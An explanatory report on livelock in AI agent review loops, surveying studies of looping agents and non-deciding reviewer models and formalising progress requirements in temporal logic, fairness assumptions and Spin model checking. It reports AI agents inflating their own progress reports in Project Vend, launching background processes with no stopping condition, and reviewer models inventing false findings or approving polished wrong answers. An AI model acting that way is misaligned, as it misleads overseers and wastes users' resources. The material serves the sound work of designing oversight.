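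Suppose an agent has a 90% chance of passing each gate and can retry once without going back to the first gate. If the second attempt is independent of the first, the chance of passing each gate rises to 99%, and the share of runs that get through all twelve rises from 28% to 89%. But an agent that misunderstood a rule will often misunderstand it again. One LoopSkill run ended when the gateway rejected the agent's set-up request twice. Removing opportunities for error is more dependable. If software filled in the fields for six of the twelve gates and never got them wrong, 53% of runs would get through without retries, with the checks just as strict.

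### How often agents repeat themselves

Only one of the experiments reports livelock rates for individual models. In *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents*, Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026) gave seven models four small tasks and tools for reading files, writing files and running code. Two tasks posed a moral dilemma, such as whether to change a patient's place on a waiting list to save a child. The third was a malicious request to delete a patient's record for fun, and the fourth was a legitimate request to work out an average profit from a file of accounts. Each episode lasted at most ten turns and counted as livelock if the agent made the same tool call three or more times in a row. The table gives the results for agents that went straight to work after a brief plan.

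| Model | Dilemmas (2 episodes) | Malicious request (1 episode) | Legitimate task (1 episode) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Llama-3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Qwen-2.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Mistral-7B | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Nine of the 28 episodes met the definition. GPT-4o "livelocked" in 100% of dilemmas, but that rate is based on two episodes, and no rate in the table is based on more. All seven models came out in 2023 or 2024, several generations before the ones companies now deploy, so the table doesn't show how often current agents loop.

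An agent can score zero without making progress. According to the study's scoring of their actions, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama-3 and Mistral-7B made no tool calls on the malicious request. Declining was the right response, but it left them with no calls to repeat. Three of the four models that acted on the request looped.

On the legitimate task, one agent calculated the correct average early on but failed to detect that it was finished. It kept rereading the file and recalculating the same number until it ran out of turns. Yu and colleagues blame designs that keep no reliable record outside the model of what the agent has already done. However, their definition would miss the refund team's stall, because every revision in it is different.

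Studies of groups of agents have found the same two symptoms, repeated steps and missed stopping points. Researchers often classify these groups' failures with MAST, a 2025 taxonomy by Cemri and colleagues. According to *Agents of Chaos* (2026), Cemri and colleagues found circular exchanges and token-wasting spirals across seven frameworks for building such groups. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) lists 15.7% of failures as step repetition, in which an agent repeats earlier steps without progress, and 12.4% as failure to recognise that the task is complete.

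*Think Locally, Explain Globally* also applied the taxonomy to newer models. Step repetition was the most common failure for every model tested, with 86 instances for GPT-OSS-120B and 36 for Gemini 3 Flash. But for Gemini 3 Flash, repetition appeared more often in successful runs (71%) than in failed ones (59%). An agent investigating a problem may need to look again, so flagging agents by counting repeated steps would produce many false alarms.

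The figures also depend on how the agents are connected. In the systems behind MAST, the agents shared a workspace and a central coordinator. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026), a later taxonomy, covers agents that each keep private records, and it excludes step repetition on the grounds that this failure requires a shared process. A reviewing agent with no access to the worker's history is closer to the second arrangement, so MAST's percentages may not apply to it.

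### What users report

User complaints cover more recent agents. For *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) collected 163,487 Reddit posts from January 2025 to June 2026 and used a language model to find cases in which an agent handled a task in a way its user didn't expect. The largest of 23 categories, with 1,017 of 6,623 such cases (15.4%), was "unbounded or idle execution", meaning that the agent kept running or using resources without meaningful progress. One user of a coding agent counted 64 apologies and 294 attempts by the agent to stop itself.

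The 15.4% is a share of complaints, and the share of tasks in which agents stall could be very different because people rarely post when an agent works well. Mittal and colleagues also surveyed 73 experienced users, each of whom considered a few of the categories. Of the 17 who considered unbounded or idle execution, 11 had experienced it. The problem is therefore familiar, but they were asked only whether it had ever happened to them, so their answers don't give a rate per task. Across all 23 categories, the ranking by number of Reddit complaints was unrelated to the ranking by respondents' experience of the problems.

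The share of complaints about stopping and wasted resources, which include this category, grew by an average of 0.6 percentage points a month over the 18 months. Mittal and colleagues suggest that users now hand over larger tasks, which give agents more room to waste time and money. Another possible explanation is that the share of complaints about ignored instructions and abandoned plans fell by 0.93 points a month. Since the shares must add up to 100%, the combined share of the other groups had to grow even if agents stalled no more often than before.

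The problem isn't confined to forums. *Agents of Chaos* reports that agents with access to email, a chat service and files fell into conversations that consumed resources without end. They also responded to harmless requests by starting background processes with no condition for stopping. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026) confirmed unbounded loops in the code of 47 of 6,549 agent projects, though code that can loop forever may rarely do so.

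Stalled agents are a common complaint, but there is little research on them. Mittal and colleagues found three papers on preventing unbounded or idle execution, none of which studied agents working on behalf of a user. Separate papers call the problem "infinite agentic loop", "semantic livelock" and "agent loops", which makes the literature hard to find. Mittal and colleagues' list of 23 categories does not include a reviewer that never decides. The closest match is a remark by one survey participant, who now makes the agent ask permission before starting another costly review cycle.

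### Reviewers that don't decide

Even fewer measurements exist for stuck reviewers, partly because builders limit the number of rounds before anyone can count the stalls. *SciDER* (2026) describes a group of scientific research agents whose work a critic either passes or sends back. By default, each agent gets two retries, a limit meant to prevent stalls from "pathological reject cycles". *AstroReview* (2025), a system that reviews and revises proposals for telescope time, stops after three rounds. The loop had sometimes stalled because the writing model answered objections with superficial, nearly identical text or the reviewing model repeated essentially the same comments, but the paper doesn't report how often.

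A limit on rounds is sensible, but work that reaches it leaves the loop without the reviewer's approval. If the system doesn't record why the loop ended, an undecided item looks the same as an approved one, and the stall isn't counted in the statistics.

*Semantic Early-Stopping for Iterative LLM Agent Loops* (Shrivastava, 2026) describes an experiment in which a writer agent answered questions from supplied passages and a critic agent commented on each draft, for up to six rounds. One of the stopping rules tested ended the loop when the critic approved the draft. Under this rule, the loop averaged 6.0 rounds, both on the 20 questions used for tuning and on the 60 held back for the final test, so the critic almost never ended it early by approving a draft. The rule saved no tokens compared with always running six rounds.

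Answers from the first round scored no worse than answers from the sixth and used 86% fewer tokens. In one example, the question was whether cypress and ajuga are both genera, and the correct answer was no. The response grew from 16 words in the first draft to 162 in the fourth. The quality score rose a little at first and then levelled off, while the critic's feedback continued to include requests for more.

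This is probably the closest thing to a direct measurement of livelock in a reviewer, but it has obvious weaknesses. The writer, critic and quality judge all used a small model with 8 billion parameters. The critic's reply also counted as an approval only if it began with the word "APPROVED", so the loop would have continued past an approval worded any other way. Shrivastava doesn't say whether that happened. If it did, the fault lay in the software that read the verdict, but the loop would still have continued without need.

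A larger model can have a related problem. Song (2026), in *More Rounds, More Noise*, planted five errors in each of 30 items (code, technical documents and presentation scripts) and had Claude Opus 4.6 review them. The first review of each item produced about nine findings. On average, 2.6 findings each identified a different planted error, 5.2 matched none, and the rest were duplicates.

Song then had the model review the same items again under three conditions. The second reviewer either started fresh, saw questions left over from the first review, or saw both those questions and the author's answers. The results were similar in all three conditions. A second review found 0.3 to 0.4 more planted errors per item but added 3.2 to 4.5 false findings, roughly ten for each real one. When the reviewer could see the author's answers, it found no new genuine problems in half of the items. For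 one piece of code, it produced seven new findings. Only one was real, and the others included matters of style, speculation about performance and hypothetical edge cases.

Song calls this false positive pressure. A reviewer asked to look again comes up with something, even after it has found most of what it can find. The refund reviewer's objection to an untested helper function may well be an example. The procedure in *Adversarial Review* lets work proceed only when a fresh review finds no flaws. A reviewer that adds three or four baseless findings each time will hardly ever meet that condition, however good the code is.

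The experiment may overstate the pressure. Song instructed the second reviewer to focus on new errors when it had the author's answers, and any real flaw that Song hadn't planted counted as false. There were only two rounds, and nobody revised the items between them, so the experiment shows how a livelock could start but doesn't show one happening.

In pilot runs, the reviewer began to criticise the author's answers after seeing them, which gave the loop another way to continue. In one case, three of its four new findings were about the conversation rather than the document. After new instructions forbade this, false findings fell only from 11.4 to 10.5 per item. If a coding agent explains its changes at length, each explanation may give the reviewer something else to object to.

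Reviewing models also reject correct work. *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (2026) gives examples from mathematics in which a model confidently claimed to find an error in a correct derivation and proposed a revision that led away from the right answer. Each such objection sends work back needlessly, and an agent that complies may introduce a real error for the next review to find. The weakest reviewer in the study often did the opposite, restating wrong solutions in polished language and approving them, which would keep work moving but leave its errors in place. The study chose its examples for clarity, so they don't show how often either problem occurs.

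A reviewer can get stuck before it reaches a verdict. *When Reasoning Supervision Hurts* (2026) trained models to assess stories on 14 criteria, with some models writing out their reasoning first, as a reviewer might. Of 4,007 failures among the models that reasoned first, 3,551 (88.6%) contained loops in which the model repeated short, sensible-looking passages of its review and never reached the final report. An operator who monitored only the volume of text would have thought these models were making progress. These were reviews of fiction, and the 88.6% is a share of failures, so it could be high even if failures were rare.

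### A supervisor and a shopkeeper

The best-known stall between an AI agent and its supervising agent in something like real use happened in a small shop. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes the second phase of an experiment in which an AI agent called Claudius sold snacks and other goods to the company's staff. Claudius had lost money in the first phase, partly by handing out discounts, so Anthropic added a second agent, Seymour Cash, as chief executive. Cash set targets, received reports from Claudius in a chat channel and announced that all financial decisions needed its approval.

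Cash didn't get stuck deciding whether to treat customers leniently. It denied over a hundred requests to do so and approved about eight times as many. Discounts fell by about 80%, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled, each of which gave up all the revenue from a sale. Anthropic concluded that the business may have started making money despite Cash, its chief executive. Cash would have passed a check on whether it resolved requests, even though its decisions were poor.

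The two agents, Cash and Claudius, got stuck in their conversations with each other. Staff sometimes found in the morning that the agents had exchanged messages all night and drifted into talk of "eternal transcendence". In one message, Cash celebrated 12 hours and 47 minutes of achievement and a sales pipeline across four continents, and Claudius replied with a list of "ultimate completion metrics". The duration is Cash's own figure, and its claim about four continents suggests that agents' accounts of their own progress deserve little trust.

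Unlike in the refund team's loop, neither agent objected to anything. Each message congratulated the other agent and invited another reply. An alarm that counted rejections or returned work would not have gone off, and a count of messages or reported achievements would have made the night look very productive. Anthropic doesn't say how many nights this happened or whether any request was waiting for a decision, so we can't calculate a rate from this case.

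Cash, the supervisor, ran on the same underlying model as Claudius, the shopkeeper, and Anthropic observed that it shared many of Claudius's blind spots. This may have made the loop more likely, since neither agent tended to end a conversation that the other kept going. Firmer instructions eventually stopped the overnight exchanges.

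## How can the demand for progress be written in temporal logic?

A program can't check whether a reviewer "keeps things moving", because the phrase doesn't specify which things have to move or what counts as moving. Temporal logic makes the demand exact, but several natural ways of stating the refund team's demand would permit the stall the team wants to rule out.

### Traces and two operators

A trace represents one complete run of a system as an endless sequence of states. For the refund team, a state records where every change stands (in review, returned, approved and so on) and whether it has gone into the live code. Each action by the agent or the reviewer moves the trace to another state. If a run stops, Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, make its trace endless by repeating the last state. They define a property as a set of traces, and a system has the property if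 every trace it can produce is in the set.

The simplest statements are true or false in a single state. For example, `approved_i` means that change number *i* has received approval. Ordinary logic combines such statements with ¬ (not), ∧ (and), ∨ (or) and → (if … then). Temporal logic adds two operators that look ahead along the trace:

- `G p` ("always") means that *p* holds now and in every later state.
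- `F p` ("eventually") means that *p* holds now or in at least one later state.

Some writers use □ for G and ◇ for F.

The operators can be nested, and their order matters. `G F p` means that at every point in the trace, *p* holds then or later, so it holds infinitely often. `F G p` means that from some point on, *p* always holds. In Petrenko's example of three database nodes that keep unseating one another, "some node becomes leader" holds infinitely often. But no node stays leader permanently, so `F G leader_A` is false, as are the corresponding formulas for the other two nodes.

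When a "not" moves past "always" or "eventually", the operator switches to the other one. "Not always *p*" is the same as "eventually not *p*", and "not eventually *p*" is the same as "always not *p*".

### The refund team's specification

The team's safety property is that no item is executed before it is approved, where executing a code change means putting it live:

`G(executed_i → approved_i)`

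This works if `approved_i` stays true once the reviewer approves, and if the approval covers the exact version the agent releases. Without the second condition, the agent could get approval for one version and release another.

The progress property, for every item *i*, is:

`G(submitted_i → F resolved_i)`

Here `resolved_i` is short for `approved_i ∨ rejected_i`. An escalated change becomes resolved when the named engineer approves or rejects it, and a returned change isn't resolved. Without the outer G, which is easy to forget, the formula would apply only to the first state of the trace. If the agent hadn't submitted anything by then, the formula would be true whatever happened later.

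Both formulas follow standard patterns. In *Patterns in Property Specifications for Finite-State Verification*, Dwyer, Avrunin and Corbett collected 555 specifications from at least 35 sources and found that 92% fitted a small set of patterns. They would call the safety formula a "precedence" property (approval has to come before execution) and the progress formula a "response" property (a decision has to follow submission), and they note that the two often occur together. The refund team needs both, because a gate that never decides anything satisfies the safety formula, and a gate that promptly rejects a change but releases it anyway satisfies the progress formula.

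Dwyer and colleagues also warn that these patterns don't pair each request with its own response. If the team left out the subscripts and wrote `G(submitted → F resolved)`, the agent could submit thirty changes, and the reviewer's decision on one of them would satisfy the formula for all thirty. With the subscript *i*, every change needs its own decision.

Similar formulas already exist for AI agents. *Formalizing the Safety, Security, and Functional Properties of Agentic AI Systems* (Allegrini, Shreekumar and Celik, 2025) gives 16 for a "host agent" and 14 for the life cycle of a sub-task. The host agent splits a user's request into sub-tasks and hands them to other agents and tools. The formula `AG(Req → AF Resp)` requires that every user prompt eventually gets a response, where A means "on every path the system might take". Another formula, `EF Resp`, requires only that a response eventually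 comes on at least one path, because E means "on at least one path".

The choice between A and E matters for oversight. The refund reviewer could approve the change at any review, so a path to approval always exists. A specification written with E requires only that approval be possible, so it would hold throughout the stall.

### Livelock as a formula

To find out exactly what it means for progress to fail, put "not" in front of the progress formula and move it inwards:

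```
¬G(submitted_i → F resolved_i)
= F ¬(submitted_i → F resolved_i)
= F(submitted_i ∧ ¬F resolved_i)
= F(submitted_i ∧ G ¬resolved_i)
```

The third line follows because "if *p* then *q*" is false only when *p* is true and *q* is false. The last line means that at some point the agent submits change *i*, and from then on nobody resolves it.

This holds of the refund change, but it would also hold if the reviewing process had crashed. To separate the two, let `step` be true whenever the loop has just done something, such as reviewing or returning a change. Livelock is then

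`F(submitted_i ∧ G ¬resolved_i) ∧ G F step`

and a halt is

`F(submitted_i ∧ G ¬resolved_i) ∧ F G ¬step`

`G F step` and `F G ¬step` are negations of each other, so every trace with an unresolved change satisfies exactly one of them. Crashes and deadlocks both count as halts, and telling them apart requires more information, such as whether the process is still running.

The livelock formula is still too broad, because it also fits starvation. If the reviewer works only on other changes, the loop keeps taking steps while the refund change waits. To distinguish the two, let `step_i` be true when the loop has just worked on change *i*, and let `decided` be true when it has just resolved any change.

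| What happens to the unresolved change *i* | `G F step` | `G F step_i` | `G F decided` |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole loop is in livelock, as in the refund example | true | true | false |
| The reviewer never gets to it but resolves others (starvation) | true | false | true |
| It goes round in circles while others get through | true | true | true |
| Deadlock or crash | false | false | false |

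A team that tracks only the total number of decisions would miss the cases in the second and third rows. No finite log can confirm any of these formulas, so running systems use deadlines, which turn the demand for progress into a safety property.

### Why "something always gets decided" is too weak

`G F decided` is true when the loop never stops producing decisions, but it doesn't guarantee a decision on every change. Suppose the agent submits the refund change on Monday, along with a steady supply of small changes, and the reviewer always picks the smallest, approving one an hour forever. `G F decided` is true of this trace, even though the refund change never gets a decision.

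`G F decided` is too weak because it requires only that, at every moment, some change will later get a decision. The formula can hold even if one change never gets a decision, but the team needs every change to get one eventually.

Serving changes in order of arrival would close the gap. Alpern and Schneider class "first come, first served" as a safety property, since serving a later request ahead of an earlier one is a bad event. Only finitely many changes can be ahead of the refund change, so a reviewer that keeps resolving changes and never skips one must eventually reach it. However, whether the refund change is ever resolved also depends on where it goes in the queue when it is returned. If it stays at the front while the agent revises it, an endless argument over it blocks all thirty changes. If it goes to the back each time, the others can get through, but new arrivals can keep getting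 ahead of it, so it may starve. Blocking every change is more disruptive than starving one, but a count of decisions would reveal it.

### The Alpern and Schneider theorem

Alpern and Schneider gave the definitions of safety and liveness that are now standard. A property *P* is a **safety** property if every trace outside *P* has a finite opening part that no continuation can bring back into *P*. It is a **liveness** property if every finite opening part, however bad it looks, has some continuation that is in *P*. Writing σ for a trace, σ_n for its first *n* states, α for any finite sequence of states and β for any endless one:

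- Safety: if σ is not in *P*, there is an *n* such that, for every β, σ_n followed by β is not in *P*.
- Liveness: for every α there is a β such that α followed by β is in *P*.

By these definitions, the team's first formula is a safety property and its progress formula is a liveness property.

Their theorem, that every property is the conjunction of a safety property and a liveness property, has a short proof. For any property *P*, let *S* contain every trace whose finite opening parts could each be continued into a trace in *P*. *S* is a safety property and contains all of *P*. It may also contain traces outside *P*, in which the required good thing stays possible forever but never happens. Let *L*, the liveness property, contain every trace except those. The traces in both *S* and *L* are then exactly the traces in *P*.

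*L* is a liveness property because every finite opening part has a continuation in *L*. If the opening part can be continued into *P*, that continuation is in *L*. If it can't, all its continuations are outside *S* and therefore in *L*.

One requirement for the refund team is that the change stays out of the live code until the reviewer approves it, and that the reviewer does approve it. The safety part is that the change doesn't go live before approval, and the liveness part is that approval eventually comes. A stall is a trace that meets the safety part but fails the liveness part, so the change is never approved and stays out of the live code forever.

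The same paper also shows that two liveness properties can be impossible to meet together, which is a risk for anyone who uses several reviewers. Suppose one reviewing model requires that the shared refund code eventually sits in a helper function for good, and another requires that the helper eventually disappears for good. Both requirements are liveness properties, so no log could show that either had failed. But no code can meet both, and a team that checks each requirement separately won't find the conflict.

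### Fairness assumptions

A perfectly good reviewer makes no progress if the computer never runs it. Proofs of liveness therefore need assumptions about which possible steps actually happen. The weakest is that a system able to take some step does take one. Van Glabbeek and Höfner (2018), in *Progress, Justness and Fairness*, observe that no interesting liveness property holds without it. Often it isn't enough, and a fairness assumption has to cover a particular step. *Progress, Fairness and Justness in Process Algebra* (2015) gives formulas for the two usual kinds, which look like this for a step *a*:

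- Weak fairness: `G(G possible_a → F taken_a)`. If the step stays possible without a break, the system eventually takes it.
- Strong fairness: `G(G F possible_a → F taken_a)`. If the step becomes possible again and again, even with interruptions, the system eventually takes it.

If the agent and the reviewer run on the same machine, the scheduler might always give the agent the next turn. The refund change is in the queue and the reviewer could start on it at any moment, but the review never begins. The basic assumption still holds because the system never stops taking steps. Weak fairness for the step "start the review" rules this trace out.

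Strong fairness is needed when a step keeps becoming possible and then impossible again. Van Glabbeek and Höfner describe a clerk who serves three windows, one customer at a time. If she only ever serves window 1, the customers at window 2 wait forever. This doesn't violate weak fairness, because the step "serve window 2" stops being possible whenever she is busy. Strong fairness rules this trace out, because the step becomes possible again every time she finishes with a customer. The same applies to a reviewing model that has three queues and handles one change at a time.

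Strong fairness can also demand too much. Suppose the clerk serves the windows in rotation, which most people would call fair. A customer at window 3 who always arrives just after she starts on window 1, and leaves just before she finishes with window 2, never gets served. Strong fairness forbids this, because she could have served him at some point in each round. Van Glabbeek and Höfner suggest that the manager might reasonably accept this outcome, since the customer's own behavior causes it. They propose an intermediate assumption, under which the clerk must eventually serve a request only if it stands without a break.

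Their excuse for the clerk works less well for a reviewer. A change returned for revision also leaves the queue and comes back, and with unlucky timing it could be absent every time its turn comes, but it is absent because the reviewer sent it back. A team can avoid the problem by treating the change as waiting the whole time and keeping its turn open until the agent resubmits it.

Memory use was once an argument against strong fairness. Van Glabbeek and Höfner cite a result that a strongly fair scheduler for *n* queues needs at least *n*! states of memory, while a weakly fair one needs only *n*. For ten queues, that is 3,628,800 states against 10. But 3,628,800 states fit in 22 bits, so memory is no obstacle for the handful of queues in an oversight loop.

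Assuming fairness for the wrong step is more dangerous. In another of van Glabbeek and Höfner's examples, Bob keeps phoning Alice, who could pick up each time but may prefer to eat an apple. Every standard fairness assumption they examine implies that the two will eventually talk. But Alice may have broken up with Bob and may never answer. They conclude that fairness assumptions are unwarranted by default and justified only in special cases, such as a protocol that resends messages over a channel that won't fail forever.

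The refund reviewer is in Alice's position, since it could approve the change at every review. If the team assumes strong fairness for the step "approve", its proof that the change will be approved is circular. This mistake is easy to make by accident because some checking tools apply fairness to everything. Van Glabbeek and Höfner show that, in a model with finitely many states, strong fairness for every individual transition guarantees that the system reaches a good state if that state remains reachable from every state the system can get into. A model of the refund loop with an arrow from "in review" to "approved" would pass. The team should therefore assume fairness for scheduling and perhaps for message delivery, but never for the verdict.

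### A target that has to stop moving

The progress formula requires a decision without saying what the agent and the reviewer each have to do to reach one. A formula from cloud computing helps to divide the responsibility. Sun, Ma and colleagues, in *Anvil*, studied the controllers of Kubernetes, a widely used system for managing clusters of computers. Each controller is a control loop that works from a written description of the desired state. They call their requirement eventually stable reconciliation:

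`∀d. G(G desire(d) → F G match(d))`

The symbol ∀*d* means "for every description *d*". `desire(d)` is true while *d* is the description in force, and `match(d)` is true while the cluster fits it. So whenever a description stops changing, the cluster eventually fits it and goes on fitting it. The F in `F G match(d)` requires progress, and the G after it requires stability. Four traces show how it works:

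| Trace | What happens | Does it satisfy the formula? |
|---|---|---|
| Never matches | The description stays the same, but the cluster never fits it | No, progress fails |
| Matches, then drifts | The cluster fits the description for a while and then departs from it | No, stability fails |
| Matches and stays | The description changes once and then settles, and the cluster comes to fit the new one for good | Yes |
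| Moving target | The description never stops changing | Yes, but emptily |

Sun and colleagues describe a controller that can produce the first trace. It sets up ZooKeeper, a coordination service, by creating a network service, then a configuration, then the application itself. If it crashes after the first step, it restarts, detects the network service and skips to the application as if the configuration existed too. However often the loop runs, the configuration is never created. The second trace resembles what happened to the AWS load balancers, which kept removing healthy machines and restoring them.

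The fourth trace satisfies the formula because `G desire(d)` is false for every *d*, so the "if" part never applies. Sun and colleagues accept this because they set no limit on how long a controller may take, and no controller can be guaranteed to reach a target that keeps moving forever. The formula is still less permissive than it looks. It guarantees success only after the last change of description, but a controller cannot detect which change is the last, so it has to pursue each new description as if it were final.

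A large share of real faults also violate the formula. Sun and colleagues report that 70 of the bugs that testing tools found in 16 popular controllers (69%) left the controller unable ever to reach the desired state. *Verification and Testing of Cloud Infrastructure Systems* (Sun, 2025) gives shares of 61% and 75% for two individual tools. These percentages cover only the bugs that the tools could find, and both tools look for controllers that end up in the wrong state.

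Sun and colleagues proved that three controllers satisfy the formula, but only under assumptions about their environment. A controller can crash any number of times, but the crashes must eventually stop, because a controller that restarts at every step never finishes anything. Other controllers must also eventually stop making conflicting updates. When two controllers update the same object at once, only one can succeed, and the other could fail every time. Similarly, an agent that pushes a new version during every review could prevent a reviewer from ever giving a verdict on the current version.

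To apply the formula to the refund change, let *d* be the reviewer's list of criteria. `criteria_i(d)` means that the reviewer is currently judging change *i* by list *d*, and `meets_i(d)` means that the change satisfies everything on the list:

`∀d. G(G criteria_i(d) → F G meets_i(d))`

Each new objection from the reviewer adds a criterion to the list. If the reviewer adds one every round, no list stays in force, so the formula is true however long this goes on. The agent has done everything the formula requires. The reviewer is causing the stall, but the formula requires nothing of the reviewer.

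Two more clauses give the reviewer its share. One requires the criteria to settle, with ∃*d* meaning "for some list *d*":

`G(submitted_i → F ∃d. G criteria_i(d))`

The other requires approval once the criteria have settled and the change meets them:

`∀d. G((G criteria_i(d) ∧ G meets_i(d)) → F approved_i)`

Together, the three formulas require that after submission the criteria become final, then the change meets them, and then the reviewer approves it. If progress fails, at least one of these steps has failed, and identifying that step shows whether to investigate the agent or the reviewer. The formulas assume that the criteria can be met. If the final criteria contradict each other, no agent can satisfy them, and the reviewer should reject the change instead.

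A team could make the criteria settle by freezing the list at the first review and treating later objections as separate changes. That is risky because the reviewer might not notice a security hole until the third round. A more cautious rule would allow a fixed number of additions, perhaps only for serious flaws. The list would still settle eventually, because it could change only a finite number of times.

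### Ways to satisfy the specification emptily

A loop can satisfy a specification and still be useless, so the team should look for the reviewer that does the least work while still satisfying it. The team's two original formulas, for safety and progress, have several loopholes that would let such a reviewer pass.

A reviewer that approves everything satisfies both formulas, and so does one that rejects everything, because every change gets a prompt decision and nothing goes live without approval. Ruling out both reviewers requires a new statement, `sound_i`, which means that the version of change *i* under review is fit to go live. The reviewer must then approve only sound changes and reject only unsound ones. Combined with the progress formula, the rule about rejections gives the stronger requirement that the reviewer approve any change that is sound at the time of the decision.

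Escalating a change to nobody can satisfy the specification only if escalation counts as a resolution. The definition of `resolved_i` above prevents this, and it also covers what Allegrini and colleagues call circular delegation, in which one agent passes a task to another and gets it straight back. A safety clause requiring every escalated change to have a named owner is still worth adding, because a single log entry with an empty owner field is enough to show a breach.

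The loop might also avoid decisions by never accepting submissions. The progress formula applies only to submitted changes, so a gate that accepts none satisfies it vacuously. A specification that began at the review stage would have missed the six LoopSkill runs that failed during set-up.

Finally, the loop could close each returned change as "superseded" and give the revision a new number. If the team counted superseded changes as resolved, the refund livelock would look like a long list of resolved changes.

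| Loophole | Clause that closes it |
|---|---|
| Approve everything | `G(approved_i → sound_i)` |
| Reject everything | `G(rejected_i → ¬sound_i)` |
| Escalate to nobody | `G(escalated_i → ∃p. owner_i(p))`, and only approval or rejection counts as resolved |
| Accept no submissions | `G(proposed_i → F submitted_i)` |
| Renumber each revision | A revision keeps the number of the change it revises |

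The logic can express everything in this table except what makes a change sound. Somebody has to supply the value of `sound_i`, as with `submitted_i`. Submission is easy to read from a log, but the judgement of whether the refund code is correct has to come from outside the loop, such as from tests that the agent and the reviewer can't see, or from an engineer's independent inspection. If the reviewer supplied the value of `sound_i`, "approved" and "sound" would mean the same thing, and a reviewer that approved everything would satisfy both clauses.

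Even with a good outside judge, no real reviewer can satisfy the clauses about soundness, because one wrong approval in ten thousand permanently violates `G(approved_i → sound_i)`. These operators can't express "nearly always", so the team would have to replace the two clauses with limits on the rates of wrong approvals and wrong rejections, and estimate those rates from a sample of independently checked changes.

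## What can be checked before the loop is switched on?

Once a team has written a progress formula, it has to check whether its loop satisfies it. Before connecting any agent, the team can search a simplified model of the loop for stalls, prove that every path through the loop ends, inject faults into a test copy, and scan the code for missing limits. Most of these methods come from distributed systems, and a language model inside the loop breaks some of their assumptions.

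### Searching for a cycle without progress

Model checking searches every state that a simplified version of a system can reach. Spin, a model checker for programs made of several processes, can search for stalls. The designer puts progress labels on the states that count as real progress, and Spin looks for a run that goes on forever but at some point stops visiting those states.

*Correctness Requirements*, a textbook chapter on Spin's modelling language, points out that every run of a system with finitely many states either ends or returns to a state it has already visited. This makes the search possible, because a run that continues forever without progress must then contain a cycle with no labelled state, which the chapter calls a non-progress cycle. (It uses "livelock" differently, for an endless run that keeps passing through a state the designer has forbidden to recur.) Unlike a finite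 log, a non-progress cycle proves that progress can fail, because a system that has returned to exactly the same state can repeat the same steps forever.

A model of one refund change needs only six states:

| State | Possible next states | Progress label |
|---|---|---|
| Submitted | In review | No |
| In review | Approved, rejected, returned, escalated | No |
| Returned | Submitted | No |
| Escalated | Approved, rejected | No |
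| Approved | None | Yes |
| Rejected | None | Yes |

The search is short enough to do by hand. It starts at "submitted", which leads only to "in review". From there, "approved" and "rejected" both carry the label, and "escalated" leads only to those two, so none of these branches can stall. The last branch goes to "returned" and then back to "submitted". This cycle contains no labelled state, so Spin would report it, along with the path that leads to it. According to Spin's manual page *progress*, the search looks for runs that satisfy `<>[] np_`, which is `F G np_` in the notation of the progress formula. The term `np_` is true whenever no part of the system is at a labelled state.

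Spin would miss the stall if the team labelled the wrong state as progress. For example, they might label "returned" because the agent has received useful feedback. The manual page recommends a harmless use of the same effect, which is to label message loss as progress so that Spin ignores runs in which the network loses messages forever.

A label on one change can also hide a lack of progress on another, because Spin counts the whole system as making progress if any one process is at a labelled state. Suppose the model includes all thirty changes, with the final states of each labelled. Once the reviewer approves one change and it stays approved, every later state of the system counts as progress, so Spin will not report the refund change even if it circulates forever. The team should label the final states of only one change. Checking that change is enough if the loop treats all changes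 alike.

*Kivi* (Liu, Lim and colleagues, 2024) applied Spin to Kubernetes controllers. One test case involves a scheduler, which places programs on machines, and a descheduler, which removes badly placed ones. When their settings conflict, the descheduler removes a program, another controller replaces it, and the scheduler puts the replacement where the descheduler will remove it again. The original report of this failure described five machines and at least ten copies of the program, but Spin found the cycle with three machines and six copies. None of the eight failures tested needed a larger system.

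This suggests that the refund team could model two or three changes instead of thirty. But Liu and colleagues warn that some failures depend on proportions or absolute quantities. A small model would probably miss a collapse like the AWS lease manager's, which happened because a whole fleet needed new leases at once.

### Capping the rounds

The team can break the cycle by allowing each change three returns. The model now records how many returns are left, and the reviewer can return a change only while that number is above zero. After that, it has to approve, reject or escalate. The longest path is:

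```
(submitted, 3) → (in review, 3) → (returned, 2)
(submitted, 2) → (in review, 2) → (returned, 1)
(submitted, 1) → (in review, 1) → (returned, 0)
(submitted, 0) → (in review, 0) → approved, rejected or escalated
```

Each pass through the loop uses up one of the allowed returns, so the search never revisits a state. The model grows from six states to 14 and no longer contains a cycle. Automatically approving the change at the limit would also remove the cycle, but it would put unreviewed code live.

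Making the model slightly more realistic can bring the cycle back. If the engineer may leave an escalated change for another day, the "escalated" state leads back to itself, and Spin reports a new non-progress cycle. Removing it requires a deadline with a default outcome, such as rejection. If the engineer can send the change back to the agent with a fresh allowance of three returns, the model again contains an endless path.

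Crashes are easier to overlook. If the reviewing process dies mid-review and the change goes back to "submitted", the counter stays the same because nobody returned the change. If the reviewer crashes on the same change every time, the counter will never reach the cap. The team should count reviews started rather than returns, and save the new count before each review begins, in a place that survives the crash.

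### Proof by a decreasing measure

Spin checks a model with particular numbers, such as a limit of three returns, but a proof can cover every possible limit at once. Such a proof usually relies on a ranking function, a quantity that falls as the system works and can't fall forever.

For the capped loop, a suitable quantity is the pair (rounds left, open objections). Pairs compare like dates, with the first number as the year and the second as the month, so (2, 9) is lower than (3, 1). The pair falls in two ways:

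- When the agent fixes an objection, the second number drops by one, for example from (2, 5) to (2, 4).
- When the reviewer returns the change, the first number drops by one. The second can jump to any value, for example from (2, 0) to (1, 7), and the pair is still lower than before.

The first number starts at three rounds, so it can fall only three times. Between those falls, each fix lowers the second number, which can't go below zero, so there can be only finitely many fixes. Resubmitting a change and starting its review leave both numbers unchanged, but these two steps can't repeat without a return in between. Every path therefore ends in a decision or an escalation.

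Without the cap, the team can use only the number of open objections as its measure. The proof fails because the agent lowers that number from one to zero and the reviewer then raises it back to one. No other measure would work either, because the uncapped loop can return to an earlier state, where any measure would have the same value as before rather than a lower one.

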